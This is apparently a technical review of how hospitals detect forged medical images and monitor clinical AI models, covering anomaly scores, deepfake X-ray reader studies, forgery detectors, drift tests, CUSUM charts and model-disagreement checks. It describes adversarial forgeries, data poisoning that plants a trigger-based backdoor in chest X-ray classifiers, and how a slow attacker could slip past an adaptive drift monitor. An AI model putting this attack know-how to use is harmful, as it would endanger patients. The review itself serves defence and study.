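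The score misses any fault that leaves the features looking normal. Developers often train models on mirrored copies of images so that swapping left and right makes no difference. A model trained this way may give a mirrored X-ray ordinary features, even though the left lung now appears on the right. An X-ray from the wrong patient also passes, and so does a cancer patient's scan from which someone has cleanly erased the tumour, because its features resemble a healthy person's. But a genuine scan of a patient with a rare deformity or an unusual implant may score very high.

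### Rebuilding the image

A different approach is to test whether software trained only on good images can reproduce the new one. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. For example, it might reduce the 262,144 pixel values in a 512 × 512 CT slice to 1,000 numbers. It can rebuild ribs and lungs fairly well because they appear in thousands of its training images, but it does badly on a band of static or a metal object that appears in none of them. The score is usually the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.

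Averaging the error over a whole slice hides small faults. Suppose good images typically score about 25, and someone edits a patch of 32 × 32 pixels that the autoencoder then reconstructs with an error of 20 grey levels. The squared error inside the patch is 400, but the patch covers only 1/256 of the slice, so it adds less than 2 to the average. Scores for ordinary images vary by more than that. Scoring each patch separately would make the edit stand out, but it would also raise more alarms for pacemakers and jewellery.

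When an image gets a high score, the software can display the patches it failed to rebuild, so users know where to look. But a badly blurred X-ray may get a lower score than a sharp one, because it has so little detail to rebuild. The autoencoder also easily rebuilds convincing healthy tissue that someone has put in place of a tumour. An autoencoder with too much capacity will copy almost anything, including the faults.

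### Three ways to forge an image

An adversarial image is a forgery containing a pattern too faint for a person to see, which someone has calculated to change a model's answer. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) shows a scan that a model classified as healthy with 99.6% confidence. With such a pattern added, the model reported pneumonia with 99.9% confidence.

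Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that radiologists may fairly easily catch images that fool only the AI model, since the AI result plainly contradicts what the image shows. That protection disappears if nobody reads the image, or if the AI result decides how soon somebody does. They think radiologists can also often catch a completely fake image by comparing it with the patient's history and earlier scans. The hardest case, in their view, is a real image with a targeted change, because it can fool both the model and the radiologist.

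Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated that kind of attack on lung CT scans in *CT-GAN* (2019). Their software added or removed tumours by generating a small block of tissue that matched its surroundings, and the altered scans misled radiologists. *GAN-based medical image small region forgery detection via a two-stage cascade framework* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that each edit changes between 1/1,024 and 1/256 of the pixels in a slice.

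Ordinary detectors perform poorly because the edits are so small. Zhang and colleagues tested two standard image networks on whole slices, and they distinguished altered from genuine slices with only 56% and 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own detector examines one 32 × 32 patch at a time, combines the results into a heat map and then classifies the map, which raised accuracy to 93.5%. When they trained separate versions for added and erased tumours, the version for erased tumours did better.

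If a detector checks a scan slice by slice and wrongly flags 1% of genuine slices, about 95% of genuine scans with 300 slices will contain at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a forgery as found only if the detector flagged at least nine of ten neighbouring slices. The detector found all 11 edited regions in six altered scans and wrongly flagged one of 658 slices in two untouched scans. Eight scans are far too few to establish an error rate for a hospital, but the principle seems right because a real edit should appear in the same place in neighbouring slices. The false alarms were often at folds of clothing or calcified muscle, which a doctor can easily dismiss.

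### What radiologists notice

In the Pittsburgh study, Zhou and colleagues built a breast cancer model from the mammograms of 1,284 women, then used software to add cancer to healthy images and erase it from cancerous ones. The altered versions changed the model's answer for 69.1% of the test images it had originally classified correctly. Erasing cancer fooled the model much more often (42 of 44 cases) than adding it did (209 of 319).

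The team also asked five breast radiologists to sort 436 mammograms, half of them altered, into real and fake. Each radiologist recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes and between 61% and 100% of the real images. Their scores on the fakes didn't follow their years of experience.

The researchers then showed the radiologists 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences highlighted, and tested them again on new images. Two of the five got better at recognising fakes, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse, falling from 44% to 27%. Two also became significantly worse at recognising real images, so asking doctors to watch for forgeries can make them doubt genuine ones.

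Fakes have become far easier to make since then. Until recently a forger needed medical images and some skill to train the software, but now a typed request to a chatbot can be enough. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Radiology* that tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated.

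The first part used 77 real X-rays and 77 made with ChatGPT. The radiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, rated the quality of the images and gave diagnoses. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 radiologists volunteered that the set contained AI-generated images, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The much-quoted figure of 41% is this share of radiologists, not the share of fakes they recognised. A radiologist who became suspicious of just a few images would presumably have counted among the seven. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, adds that 76% of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

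Once the radiologists knew about the fakes, they classified 75% of the images correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by a medical image generator called RoentGen, they averaged 70%. Experience again made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. The fakes often looked too perfect, with overly smooth bones, very straight spines and unnaturally clean fractures.

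Four general-purpose AI models did no better as a group. They scored from 57% to 85% on the ChatGPT images, according to RSNA, although the abstract gives the lowest score as 56%. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, scored highest, followed by GPT-5 from the same company. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick both scored below 60%. A model may be better at recognising images made by its own company's models than by others, which would be little help against a forger who can choose any tool.

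The researchers ran that study in mid-2025, and image generators have improved since. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four radiologists on 320 real X-rays and 1,280 fakes from two newer models by OpenAI and Google. The radiologists knew they were looking for fakes but recognised only 45.0% of them. They accepted 92.4% of the real images as genuine.

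Radiologists recognised fewer fake X-rays when the fakes were made from real ones. Wang and colleagues used a model to make half of their fakes from a written description alone, and the radiologists recognised 56.1% of these. For the other half, the model also received a real, healthy X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age, and added the disease to it. The radiologists recognised 34.0% of these. The lower figure is more relevant to tampering because an intruder in a hospital archive has plenty of real X-rays to start from. Comparing a fake side by side with the real diseased X-ray that its description was based on helped, but radiologists rarely have that X-ray.

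The same seems to be true of MRI. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists judged whether MRI images were real or had been generated by software from real scans of another type. They scored 49% and 52%, no better than guessing, and labelled most images as real. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reported that radiologists in a different study identified about three in four synthetic CT and MRI images. According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 80.7% when the radiologist's specialty matched the image.

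### Forgery detectors and unfamiliar forgeries

Software trained to recognise forgeries can score close to 100% on the kinds of forgery it has seen. A hospital needs to know how it performs on other kinds, because an attacker may use a generator that was not in the training set.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CTForensics* by training seven detectors on real CT slices and fakes from one generator, HA-GAN, and then testing them on fakes from ten generators. Each test set was half real and half fake, so a detector that labels every image real scores 50%. The table shows the accuracy of three of the detectors on some of the generators.

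| Source of the fakes | ResNet-50, a standard image network | FreqNet | Li and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HA-GAN (used in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CT-GAN, added or erased tumours | 50% | 98% | 90% |
| Stable Diffusion, added or erased tumours | 50% | 98% | 91% |
| MedSyn, CT images from text | 100% | 54% | 81% |
| Text2CT, CT images from text | 50% | 93% | 99% |
| Average of all ten generators | 62% | 87% | 96% |

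The standard network detects HA-GAN images perfectly but fails on half of the other generators. FreqNet and the new detector do better because they look for statistical traces that many generators leave in an image's fine detail. Each still has a weak spot that its results on HA-GAN would not have revealed. These traces can also be fragile. When the researchers blurred about half of the test images, FreqNet's average fell from 87% to 76%, while the new detector's barely changed.

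The new detector's lower scores come mostly from a badly placed threshold. On MedSyn, it ranked nearly all fakes as more suspicious than nearly all real slices, but it misclassified many images at the standard threshold of 0.5. A hospital could choose a better threshold using its own genuine images.

A more serious concern about the 96% is that the detectors could have scored well partly by recognising which collection a scan came from. All the real slices, in training and testing, came from one collection, while the scans with edited tumours came from elsewhere. The detectors also shrank each slice to 128 × 128 pixels, which leaves only about 8 × 8 pixels for an edit by CT-GAN. A detector that relies on differences between collections might flag genuine scans from a new hospital as forgeries. Testing the detectors on untouched scans from several hospitals would show whether this happens.

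*MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this problem by editing real images. Its collection has 30,000 genuine chest X-rays, brain MRIs and photographs of the retina, 30,000 healthy images with a disease added, and 30,000 diseased images with the disease removed. Ten image editors made the changes. The detector first marks the region it finds suspicious, then gives a verdict with a written explanation that a radiologist can check.

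With all ten editors in its training data, the detector was 99.2% accurate. When the researchers left four editors out of the training, its accuracy fell to 93.9%, while the best rival detector's fell from 91.6% to 85.6%. The test still included fakes from the other six editors, so the detector's accuracy on the four unfamiliar ones must have been lower, at about 87% if its accuracy on the familiar ones stayed at 99%. In another test, the researchers left every image with an added disease out of the training, and the detector then recognised 93.4% of those images.

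The detector's explanations are less trustworthy than its verdicts. The region it marked overlapped only loosely with the true edit, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Other AI models, not radiologists, graded its reasoning. A version that gave only a verdict was slightly more accurate, at 99.4%.

Larger image collections should help detect unfamiliar forgeries. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) introduced a collection covering six types of medical image and twelve generators, though Li and colleagues object that it includes only one method of generating CT images. New generators appear every few months, so any fixed collection will soon be out of date.

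None of these tests involved a forger who was trying to evade the detector. Levy and colleagues tested five published defences for medical imaging against an attacker who knew how the defence worked, and all five failed. Two relied on how far an image's features were from those of normal images, much like the Mahalanobis score. High accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore no evidence that a detector will stop a determined attacker. The researchers instead recommend securing the systems that hold the images and signing images at capture.

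### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector that kept its accuracy in every hospital would raise mostly false alarms, because forged images are so rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of forged studies (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of genuine ones (its specificity). If it screened a million studies, ten of them forged, it would flag about 10,000 genuine studies and nine or ten forged ones.

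| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Genuine | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

The detector catches about 9.5 forgeries and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to investigate each alarm, checking them all would take nearly 1,700 hours, and the staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before then.

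This problem does not show up in the reader studies and detector tests because at least half of their images were fake. At the accuracy Wang and colleagues measured, radiologists screening the same million studies would catch four or five of the forgeries and wrongly suspect about 76,000 genuine images. The detector from Chen and colleagues wrongly flagged 0.8% of genuine images at its best and 7.1% after training without the four editors, which would mean roughly 7,600 or 71,000 false alarms in a million studies.

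For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise at most nine or ten false alarms per million images, which requires a specificity of about 99.999%. Demonstrating that specificity would require testing about 300,000 genuine images without a single false alarm. Li and colleagues used roughly 15,000 genuine images and Chen and colleagues roughly 10,000, so neither test set could show that a detector is specific enough, even if it made no mistakes.

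Requiring a second detector to agree before flagging an image could reduce the false alarms. If the second detector were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, false alarms would fall from 10,000 to 100, and the pair would still catch nine of the ten forgeries. In practice, two detectors often misclassify the same unusual images, so the improvement would be smaller.

Screening fewer studies is usually better. Suppose the hospital discovers that an intruder had access to one archive server for a weekend, when the server handled 1,000 studies, including all ten forgeries. The same detector raises about 19 alarms, about half of them for real forgeries. The hospital can compare each flagged study with the scanner's copy, if the scanner still has it, or repeat the scan.

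## Monitoring inputs and outputs over time

Some faults can't be detected from a single case. If a new test kit gives results 5% higher than the old one, each result is still plausible for the patient, so it passes every range rule and gets an ordinary anomaly score. Detecting the fault requires comparing many results from before the change with many from after it.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, caught a fault like this. Clalit uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact those at highest risk first. One of the model's 48 inputs is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new LDH test kit. By the middle of the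 year, its monitoring system had detected a shift in the distribution of LDH values, and an investigation traced the shift to the kit.

The shift grew slowly because a patient's input changed only when the patient had another blood test. To measure the effect, the researchers reran the model at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the kit would have moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1 point for about 1%. Few patients would have gone without a nurse's call as a result, because this model doesn't depend much on LDH. The same shift in a more important input could have changed who got help.

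### Reference, window and statistic

To monitor a system, a hospital compares recent cases with older ones. It has to choose the older cases (the reference), the number of recent cases to collect before each comparison (the window) and the quantity to compare (the statistic).

The reference should come from a period when the hospital has good reason to think the system worked, such as the first months after installation, if the integrity checks passed and radiologists were reviewing the results closely. If a converter was already inverting some images during those months, the monitoring software will treat inverted images as normal and raise an alarm when someone repairs the converter. Pneumonia is more common in winter, so comparing January with July will raise an alarm every year. The previous January is a better reference for this January, provided the scanners and the model have not changed.

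A longer window can reveal smaller changes but takes longer to fill. Suppose a chest X-ray product analyses 200 exams a day and normally flags 10% of them. By chance alone, the daily flag rate varies with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, so a fall to 7% on one day could easily be chance. The weekly rate varies by only 0.8 points, so the same fall over a week is very unlikely to be chance.

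Windows should also cover complete cycles of hospital activity, usually whole weeks. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged the output of a model that estimates tetanus severity from a pulse sensor. At night, 39.8% of its alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day. A window with too many nights would make the model appear to have changed.

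The best statistic depends on the fault. The share of empty fields reveals a lost field, and the average brightness at the edge of the image reveals inverted X-rays. The flag rate can respond to a fault anywhere between the scanner and the final decision, since every step affects the output, so it gives little idea of where the fault is. A hospital can easily track a dozen such numbers if it keeps a record of each case. Noori and colleagues propose a common format for these records, called MedLog. Its nine fields include the model version, the inputs, the outputs and, once known, the patient's outcome.

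### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same source. Guan and colleagues write the general form as follows, where P_ref is the distribution of the reference cases, P_cur is the distribution of the current window, δ is some measure of the difference between them and ε is a threshold:

raise an alarm if δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

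The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single number such as a blood result or a model's score. For every possible cut-off x, it compares the share of reference cases at or below x, written F_ref(x), with the share of current cases at or below x, written F_cur(x). The statistic D is the largest gap:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_cur(x)|

Suppose a hospital takes 200 scores from the reference period and 200 from this week. In the reference sample, 120 scores (60%) are 0.10 or lower, compared with 84 (42%) this week, so the gap is 0.18. If no other cut-off gives a larger gap, D is 0.18.

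The hospital can find out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large by shuffling the cases. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, did this with two groups of 200 and 999 shuffles, though with a different statistic. For D, the steps are:

1. Pool the 400 scores and split them at random into two groups of 200.
2. Compute D for the two random groups.
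3. Repeat this 999 times and count the shuffles in which D is at least 0.18. Call this number b.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + b) / (1 + 999).

If two shuffles reach 0.18, the p-value is 0.003. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the scores have probably changed.

The usual threshold of 0.05 is too loose for routine monitoring. A hospital that tested all 48 inputs of a model like Clalit's every week would get two or three false alarms each time. Dividing 0.05 by 48 gives a threshold of about 0.001, but that is the smallest p-value that 999 shuffles can produce, so the hospital would also need more shuffles.

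Large samples, by contrast, can make a difference statistically significant even when nobody in the clinic would notice it. With 100,000 cases in each group, for example, a gap of one percentage point gives a p-value well below 0.001. The hospital should therefore also decide how large a gap has to be before anyone investigates.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one variable at a time. For images, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between the average features of the reference images and those of the images in the window. The same shuffling procedure then gives a p-value.

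### A control chart for small, lasting changes

A hospital that tests each week separately throws away the evidence from earlier weeks. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps it by adding up small deviations until they become too large to be chance. To detect a fall in the number of flags, the hospital updates the chart each day with this formula:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ − x_t) − k)

Here x_t is the number of flags on day t, μ is the normal daily average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at 0 and never goes below it. The chart signals when S exceeds a limit, h. To detect a rise, the hospital runs a second chart with x_t − μ in place of μ − x_t.

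For the product that analyses 200 exams a day and flags 10% of them, μ is 20 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 4.24. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fault that lowers the flag rate to 7%, or 14 flags a day. A common rule sets the allowance to half the change, here 3, and the limit to five standard deviations, here 21.2. The table shows invented data for eight days after such a fault begins.

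| Day of the fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 15 | 12 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| Chart value | 2 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 25 |

On day 2, for example, the chart adds 20 − 12 − 3, or 5, to the previous value of 2. No single count in the table is alarming, since even the lowest, 11, is only about two standard deviations below normal. But the chart passes 21.2 on day 8.

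With the fault, the CUSUM chart rises by 3 a day on average, so it typically signals after 7 to 8 days. By then, about 45 patients have lost a flag. A simpler rule that raises an alarm only when one day's count is more than three standard deviations below normal would take about five weeks on average. The chart takes longer to detect smaller faults, with an average wait of about four months if a fault removes only two flags a day.

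If the daily counts varied only by chance, this chart would give a false alarm about once every 16 years. Real counts vary more, because referrals come in bursts and holidays change the mix of patients. If the true standard deviation were 6 instead of 4.24, the same chart would give a false alarm about every seven months. The hospital should therefore calculate the standard deviation from its own past counts.

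### Faults in a small subgroup

Suppose the fault instead removes every flag in one subgroup of 4 patients a day, such as those from the dialysis unit, and doesn't affect anyone else's results. If these patients normally have the same 10% flag rate, the hospital loses an average of 0.4 flags a day, and the overall average falls from 20 to 19.6. This drop is much smaller than the allowance of 3, so the overall chart keeps returning to zero. The chart would take years to signal, and the signal would be hard to tell from a false alarm.

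A separate chart for dialysis patients would reveal the fault quickly, but only if someone had thought to create one. After 11 days it would show 44 patients and no flags. At a normal flag rate of 10%, the probability of that is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%.

Charting every subgroup also has limits. In an unaffected subgroup of this size, a run of 44 patients without a flag occurs about every eight months. With 50 such charts, the hospital would get a false alarm about every five days. Reducing that to one a year across all the charts would mean waiting for a run of about 85 patients without a flag, which would take three weeks. If a backdoor responds to a small mark in the image, the health record has no field that identifies the patients in the subgroup.

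The Mount Sinai Health System in New York found a subgroup fault of this kind in a model that predicts whether patients will miss an appointment. Noori and colleagues analysed 2.9 million predictions, of which only 2,122 (0.07%) were for evening appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of the evening patients would miss their appointments, but 58.5% did. Because evening appointments were so rare, this error had almost no effect on the overall figures. Women's health visits were far more common in the evening than at other times, and the model seems not to have learned how those patients behave.

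The same researchers used a CUSUM chart to monitor a model at the University Hospital of Bern that warns of organ failure in intensive care. For each 18-day period, they computed the difference between men and women in the model's AUC. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chart used an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of four standard deviations.

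For circulatory failure, the chart briefly reached 0.231, just over its limit of 0.225. The researchers think this happened because some periods had few patients, which seems right, since the study included only 64 women. They also estimated the normal average and standard deviation from just the first two periods, so the limit was very unreliable.

### Drift experiments

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The study compared the AUC over time of a model that classified each image for 14 findings with the results of three drift detectors that needed no labels. One detector used image features from an autoencoder, another used the model's outputs, and the third used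 both. All three compared windows of data using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

The model's average AUC hardly moved during the first wave of COVID-19, but the combined detector signaled a change after a delay. It also detected the end of the wave.

The team then created artificial shifts by changing the mix of patients, with 4,000 images in the reference and 4,000 in the window. The combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they drew more images from one hospital site, the averages across all findings changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings were more likely to reveal the shift.

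With 4,000 images, the detector picked up a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500, the p-value never fell below 0.1. A hospital with 200 exams a day would need 20 days to collect 4,000 images, so this kind of test is too slow to stop a sudden fault.

When one model serves several hospitals, its supplier can pool all the outputs or monitor each site separately. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, December 2025) examines this choice using scores from a model that predicts from MRI scans whether chemotherapy will completely clear a breast tumour. Rafael-Palou and colleagues divided the patients into four sites according to the source of the scans, inserted artificial drift into the scores and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each window of scores.

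| Monitoring scheme | Drifted windows detected | Normal windows passed | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled, compared with the development data | 55% | 93% | 0.67 |
| Each site, compared with all the development data | 90% | 65% | 0.72 |
| Each site, compared with its own development data | 86% | 86% | 0.77 |
| Each site, compared with its first live window | 66% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Each site, compared with an adaptive reference | 82% | 79% | 0.74 |

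The F1 score combines the share of drifted windows detected with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Pooling gave the fewest false alarms but missed almost half the drifted windows, because normal results from the other sites diluted the change. Comparing each site with its own earlier data worked best, but about one normal window in seven still set off an alarm, which would mean around seven false alarms a year at a site that tests weekly. The simulation used only a few hundred patients, and two sites had just 11 and 14 reference cases, so the ranking is more useful than the exact figures.

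A newly connected hospital often has no development data of its own. The adaptive scheme gets around this by mixing two references:

P_ref = λ × P_global + (1 − λ) × P_site

The reference starts with the data from all sites (P_global) and gives more weight to the hospital's own results (P_site) as they come in. To keep faulty data out, the software updates the reference only when the test finds no drift. But someone who lowered a model's scores very slowly could stay below the alarm threshold each week and gradually shift the reference too. A hospital can guard against this by keeping a copy of the original reference and comparing new results with it every few months.

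Rafael-Palou and colleagues also compute the share of sites that detect drift at the same time. If all four hospitals raise an alarm in the week of a software update, the update is an obvious possible cause, whereas an alarm at only one hospital suggests a local cause.

### Monitoring without outcome labels

A label is the correct answer for a case, such as a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. Drift detectors are attractive because they don't need labels, but without labels they can't show whether the model's answers have become worse.

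Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, applied a model that recognises tumours in microscope images to tissue from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different type. Four measures of drift all detected a shift at both of the other hospitals. As measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), images from each differed from the reference about 25 times as much as batches of reference images normally did.

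The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one of the two hospitals and rose slightly at the other. Yet one of the drift measures, the Mahalanobis distance, was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose. The new scanner there had changed how the images looked without making tumours harder to recognise.

Guan and Zhou therefore propose watching the model's confidence. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image i and n is the number of images, their index is:

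C = (2/n) × Σ |pᵢ − 0.5|

An image with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 contributes 0.8, and one with a probability of 0.55 contributes 0.1. The index fell by between 0.05 and 0.06 at the hospital where the AUC collapsed and rose by between 0.09 and 0.12 at the other. An entropy-based version of the index moved in the same directions.

Two hospitals are very little evidence for a general rule, even though each one's images were split into 20 batches. The index also can't detect a model that is confidently wrong. If a faulty label map swaps "tumour" and "normal", every probability p becomes 1 − p, which reverses every answer but leaves the index unchanged. A backdoor that makes the model confidently report healthy tissue would not lower the index either. The test batches were always half tumours. In a clinic, a week with many borderline cases could lower the index even if nothing was wrong.

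Badea and colleagues separated detectable changes from harmful ones more strictly. They took two public chest X-ray models and altered the internal features in directions that don't affect the final layer's outputs. A detector that monitored the features raised an alarm in all six tests of these harmless changes, while one that monitored the outputs raised none. The researchers also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output detector in 52%.

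They then checked which signals could predict how much the models' Brier scores worsened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome (0 or 1). The average change in the output probabilities was the best predictor, while the feature signals did no better than guessing the average increase in Brier score every time. But when the researchers measured the loss of AUC instead, a feature signal was the best predictor.

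A hospital can reasonably monitor both features and outputs and, if only the features trigger an alarm, check some labels before switching anything off. The study was artificial, though. Neither model reached the researchers' minimum accuracy on these X-rays, and real faults may behave differently from the 30 alterations.

### When the labels arrive late

Once labels are available, a hospital can measure performance directly. It tracks a measure such as AUC or the share of pneumonias detected, and raises an alarm when the value falls more than a set margin below the original validation result. The main problem is that labels can take a long time to arrive. Mount Sinai knows the same day whether a patient missed an appointment, and a radiologist's report usually takes hours or days. But Clalit's model predicts hospital admission within a year, so Clalit could not fully assess its March 2023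 predictions until March 2024, whereas the drift detector found the LDH problem within months.

The hospital should group cases by prediction date and wait until the whole group's follow-up has ended, because earlier counts can be misleading. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 of 1,000 patients will be admitted within a year. After three months, perhaps 40 have been admitted, so the model seems to have predicted far too many admissions. If the hospital doesn't want to wait, it can compare the 40 with the three-month count for an earlier group with similar predictions.

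Labels also cost money when an expert has to produce them. Suppose 5% of X-rays show pneumonia, and a fault lowers the share that the model detects from 90% to 80%. Among 50 pneumonia cases, the model would miss about 5 normally and about 10 with the fault. Without the fault, 10 or more misses would occur only about 2.5% of the time, so 50 cases are roughly enough to reveal it. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day sees 50 cases in about five days, but if an expert rechecks only 20 randomly chosen X-rays a day, collecting 50 cases takes about 50 days.

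Comparing the AI result with the radiologist's routine report takes almost no extra work, but a radiologist who has seen the AI result may repeat its mistakes. For a random sample of cases, the hospital could hide the AI result until the radiologist has written the report. The sample has to include X-rays that the AI did not flag, since only those can contain something it missed.

Some hospitals use software to extract labels from written reports. Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect this software too. They cite research showing that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so an increase in obese patients could make the labels less accurate.

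The model can also influence its own labels. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of the alarms for circulatory failure, compared with 60% at other times. That may be because doctors were responding to the same deterioration that the model detected. But a raised lactate level is part of the study's definition of circulatory failure. If alarms lead to more tests, those tests will confirm more cases among the patients the model flagged, and the model will look better than it is. If an alarm leads to treatment that prevents the failure, the record will show a false alarm, and the model will look worse than it is.

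The Bern records revealed a fault that a drift detector alone could hardly have identified. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about, so it treated missing information as a sign of low risk. The developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect, because their test left out the moments when recent measurements were missing.

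Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels. This saves money, but a fault that causes no visible drift, such as a backdoor that affects only a few patients, would never trigger the labelling. Also labelling a small random sample every week would give the hospital some chance of finding such a fault.

### Disagreement between models

A hospital can also run a second model on the same cases and monitor how often the two disagree, which makes it easier to rule out a change in the patients. In the dialysis example, 44 patients without a flag could mean that the model is faulty or that these patients happened to be healthy. Suppose a second model flags four of the 44, and the first model normally agrees with 70% of the second model's flags. The chance that the first model would flag none of the four is 0.3⁴, or about 1%. This method detects the fault no faster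 than the subgroup chart, but a run of healthy patients can no longer explain the missing flags.

Abtahi and colleagues propose a system of this kind called MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity). MEDLEY would show clinicians where several models disagree, instead of merging their answers into one as many systems do. The researchers suggest a different set of models for each of their hypothetical attacks. A hospital would run the current version of its model, the two previous versions and models from other suppliers to guard against someone adding altered X-rays to an archive before retraining. It would compare products from several suppliers to guard against a poisoned model from one of them.

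Some disagreement is normal, so the hospital would first have to measure the usual rate. Abtahi and colleagues note that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. They suggest looking for disagreement that rises suddenly in one group of patients, clusters in time or concentrates on one decision. If one supplier's model disagrees with all the others, that model may be compromised. If different models agree with each other but not with their older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

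Language models are harder to monitor this way because they may answer the same question differently each time. At UC San Diego Health, Noori and colleagues repeatedly ran a language model on the same questions about sepsis patients' records. Its answers matched 98.9% of the time on whether the patient had refused treatment, but only 86.4% on whether the patient had an infection. Each question therefore needs its own baseline. Updates can also change a model's answers. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, changed 25.5% of its answers to a radiology exam when researchers repeated the questions several months later.

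Nobody has shown that MEDLEY works in a hospital. Abtahi and colleagues label all its configurations "unvalidated" and say they have not assessed the computing costs or the clinical feasibility. They also don't know how many alerts it would produce or how many would be false. If two models disagree on 5% of 200 exams a day, someone must review ten cases daily even when nothing has gone wrong. Licences for several competing products would add to the cost.

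The models may also share a fault. Two suppliers may have built their products on the same poisoned public model, and older versions of a product may contain the same backdoor as the current one. If a converter damages the image before the models receive it, they may all give the same wrong answer.

A hospital could start by keeping the previous version of the AI running on a spare computer for a few weeks after each update, giving both versions the same cases and reviewing the ones where they disagree. This would reveal a bad update if the previous version was sound.

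## Inspecting the model and its training data for hidden faults

Comparing versions of a model cannot reveal a backdoor that all of them contain. Finding it requires examining the model's training data, its internal calculations, or its answers to well-chosen questions.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

During training, software adjusts a model's weights to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chest X-rays, and someone has put a small white square in the corner of 200 that show pneumonia and relabelled them as normal. A model that had learned only what pneumonia looks like would contradict the labels on these 200. It can match them by also learning that a white square means "normal". This extra rule, called a backdoor, barely changes how the model handles the other training images because none of them has the square. If none of 5,000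 test X-rays has it either, the backdoor doesn't change any of the model's test answers.

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a September 2026 preprint, Tamang tested small models trained on public chest X-rays. Without poisoning, the models classified 86.6% of the test images correctly on average. With 1% of the training images poisoned, they classified 86.9% correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal the poisoning. But when Tamang added the backdoor trigger to test images that showed pneumonia, the poisoned models classified 98.9% of them as normal.

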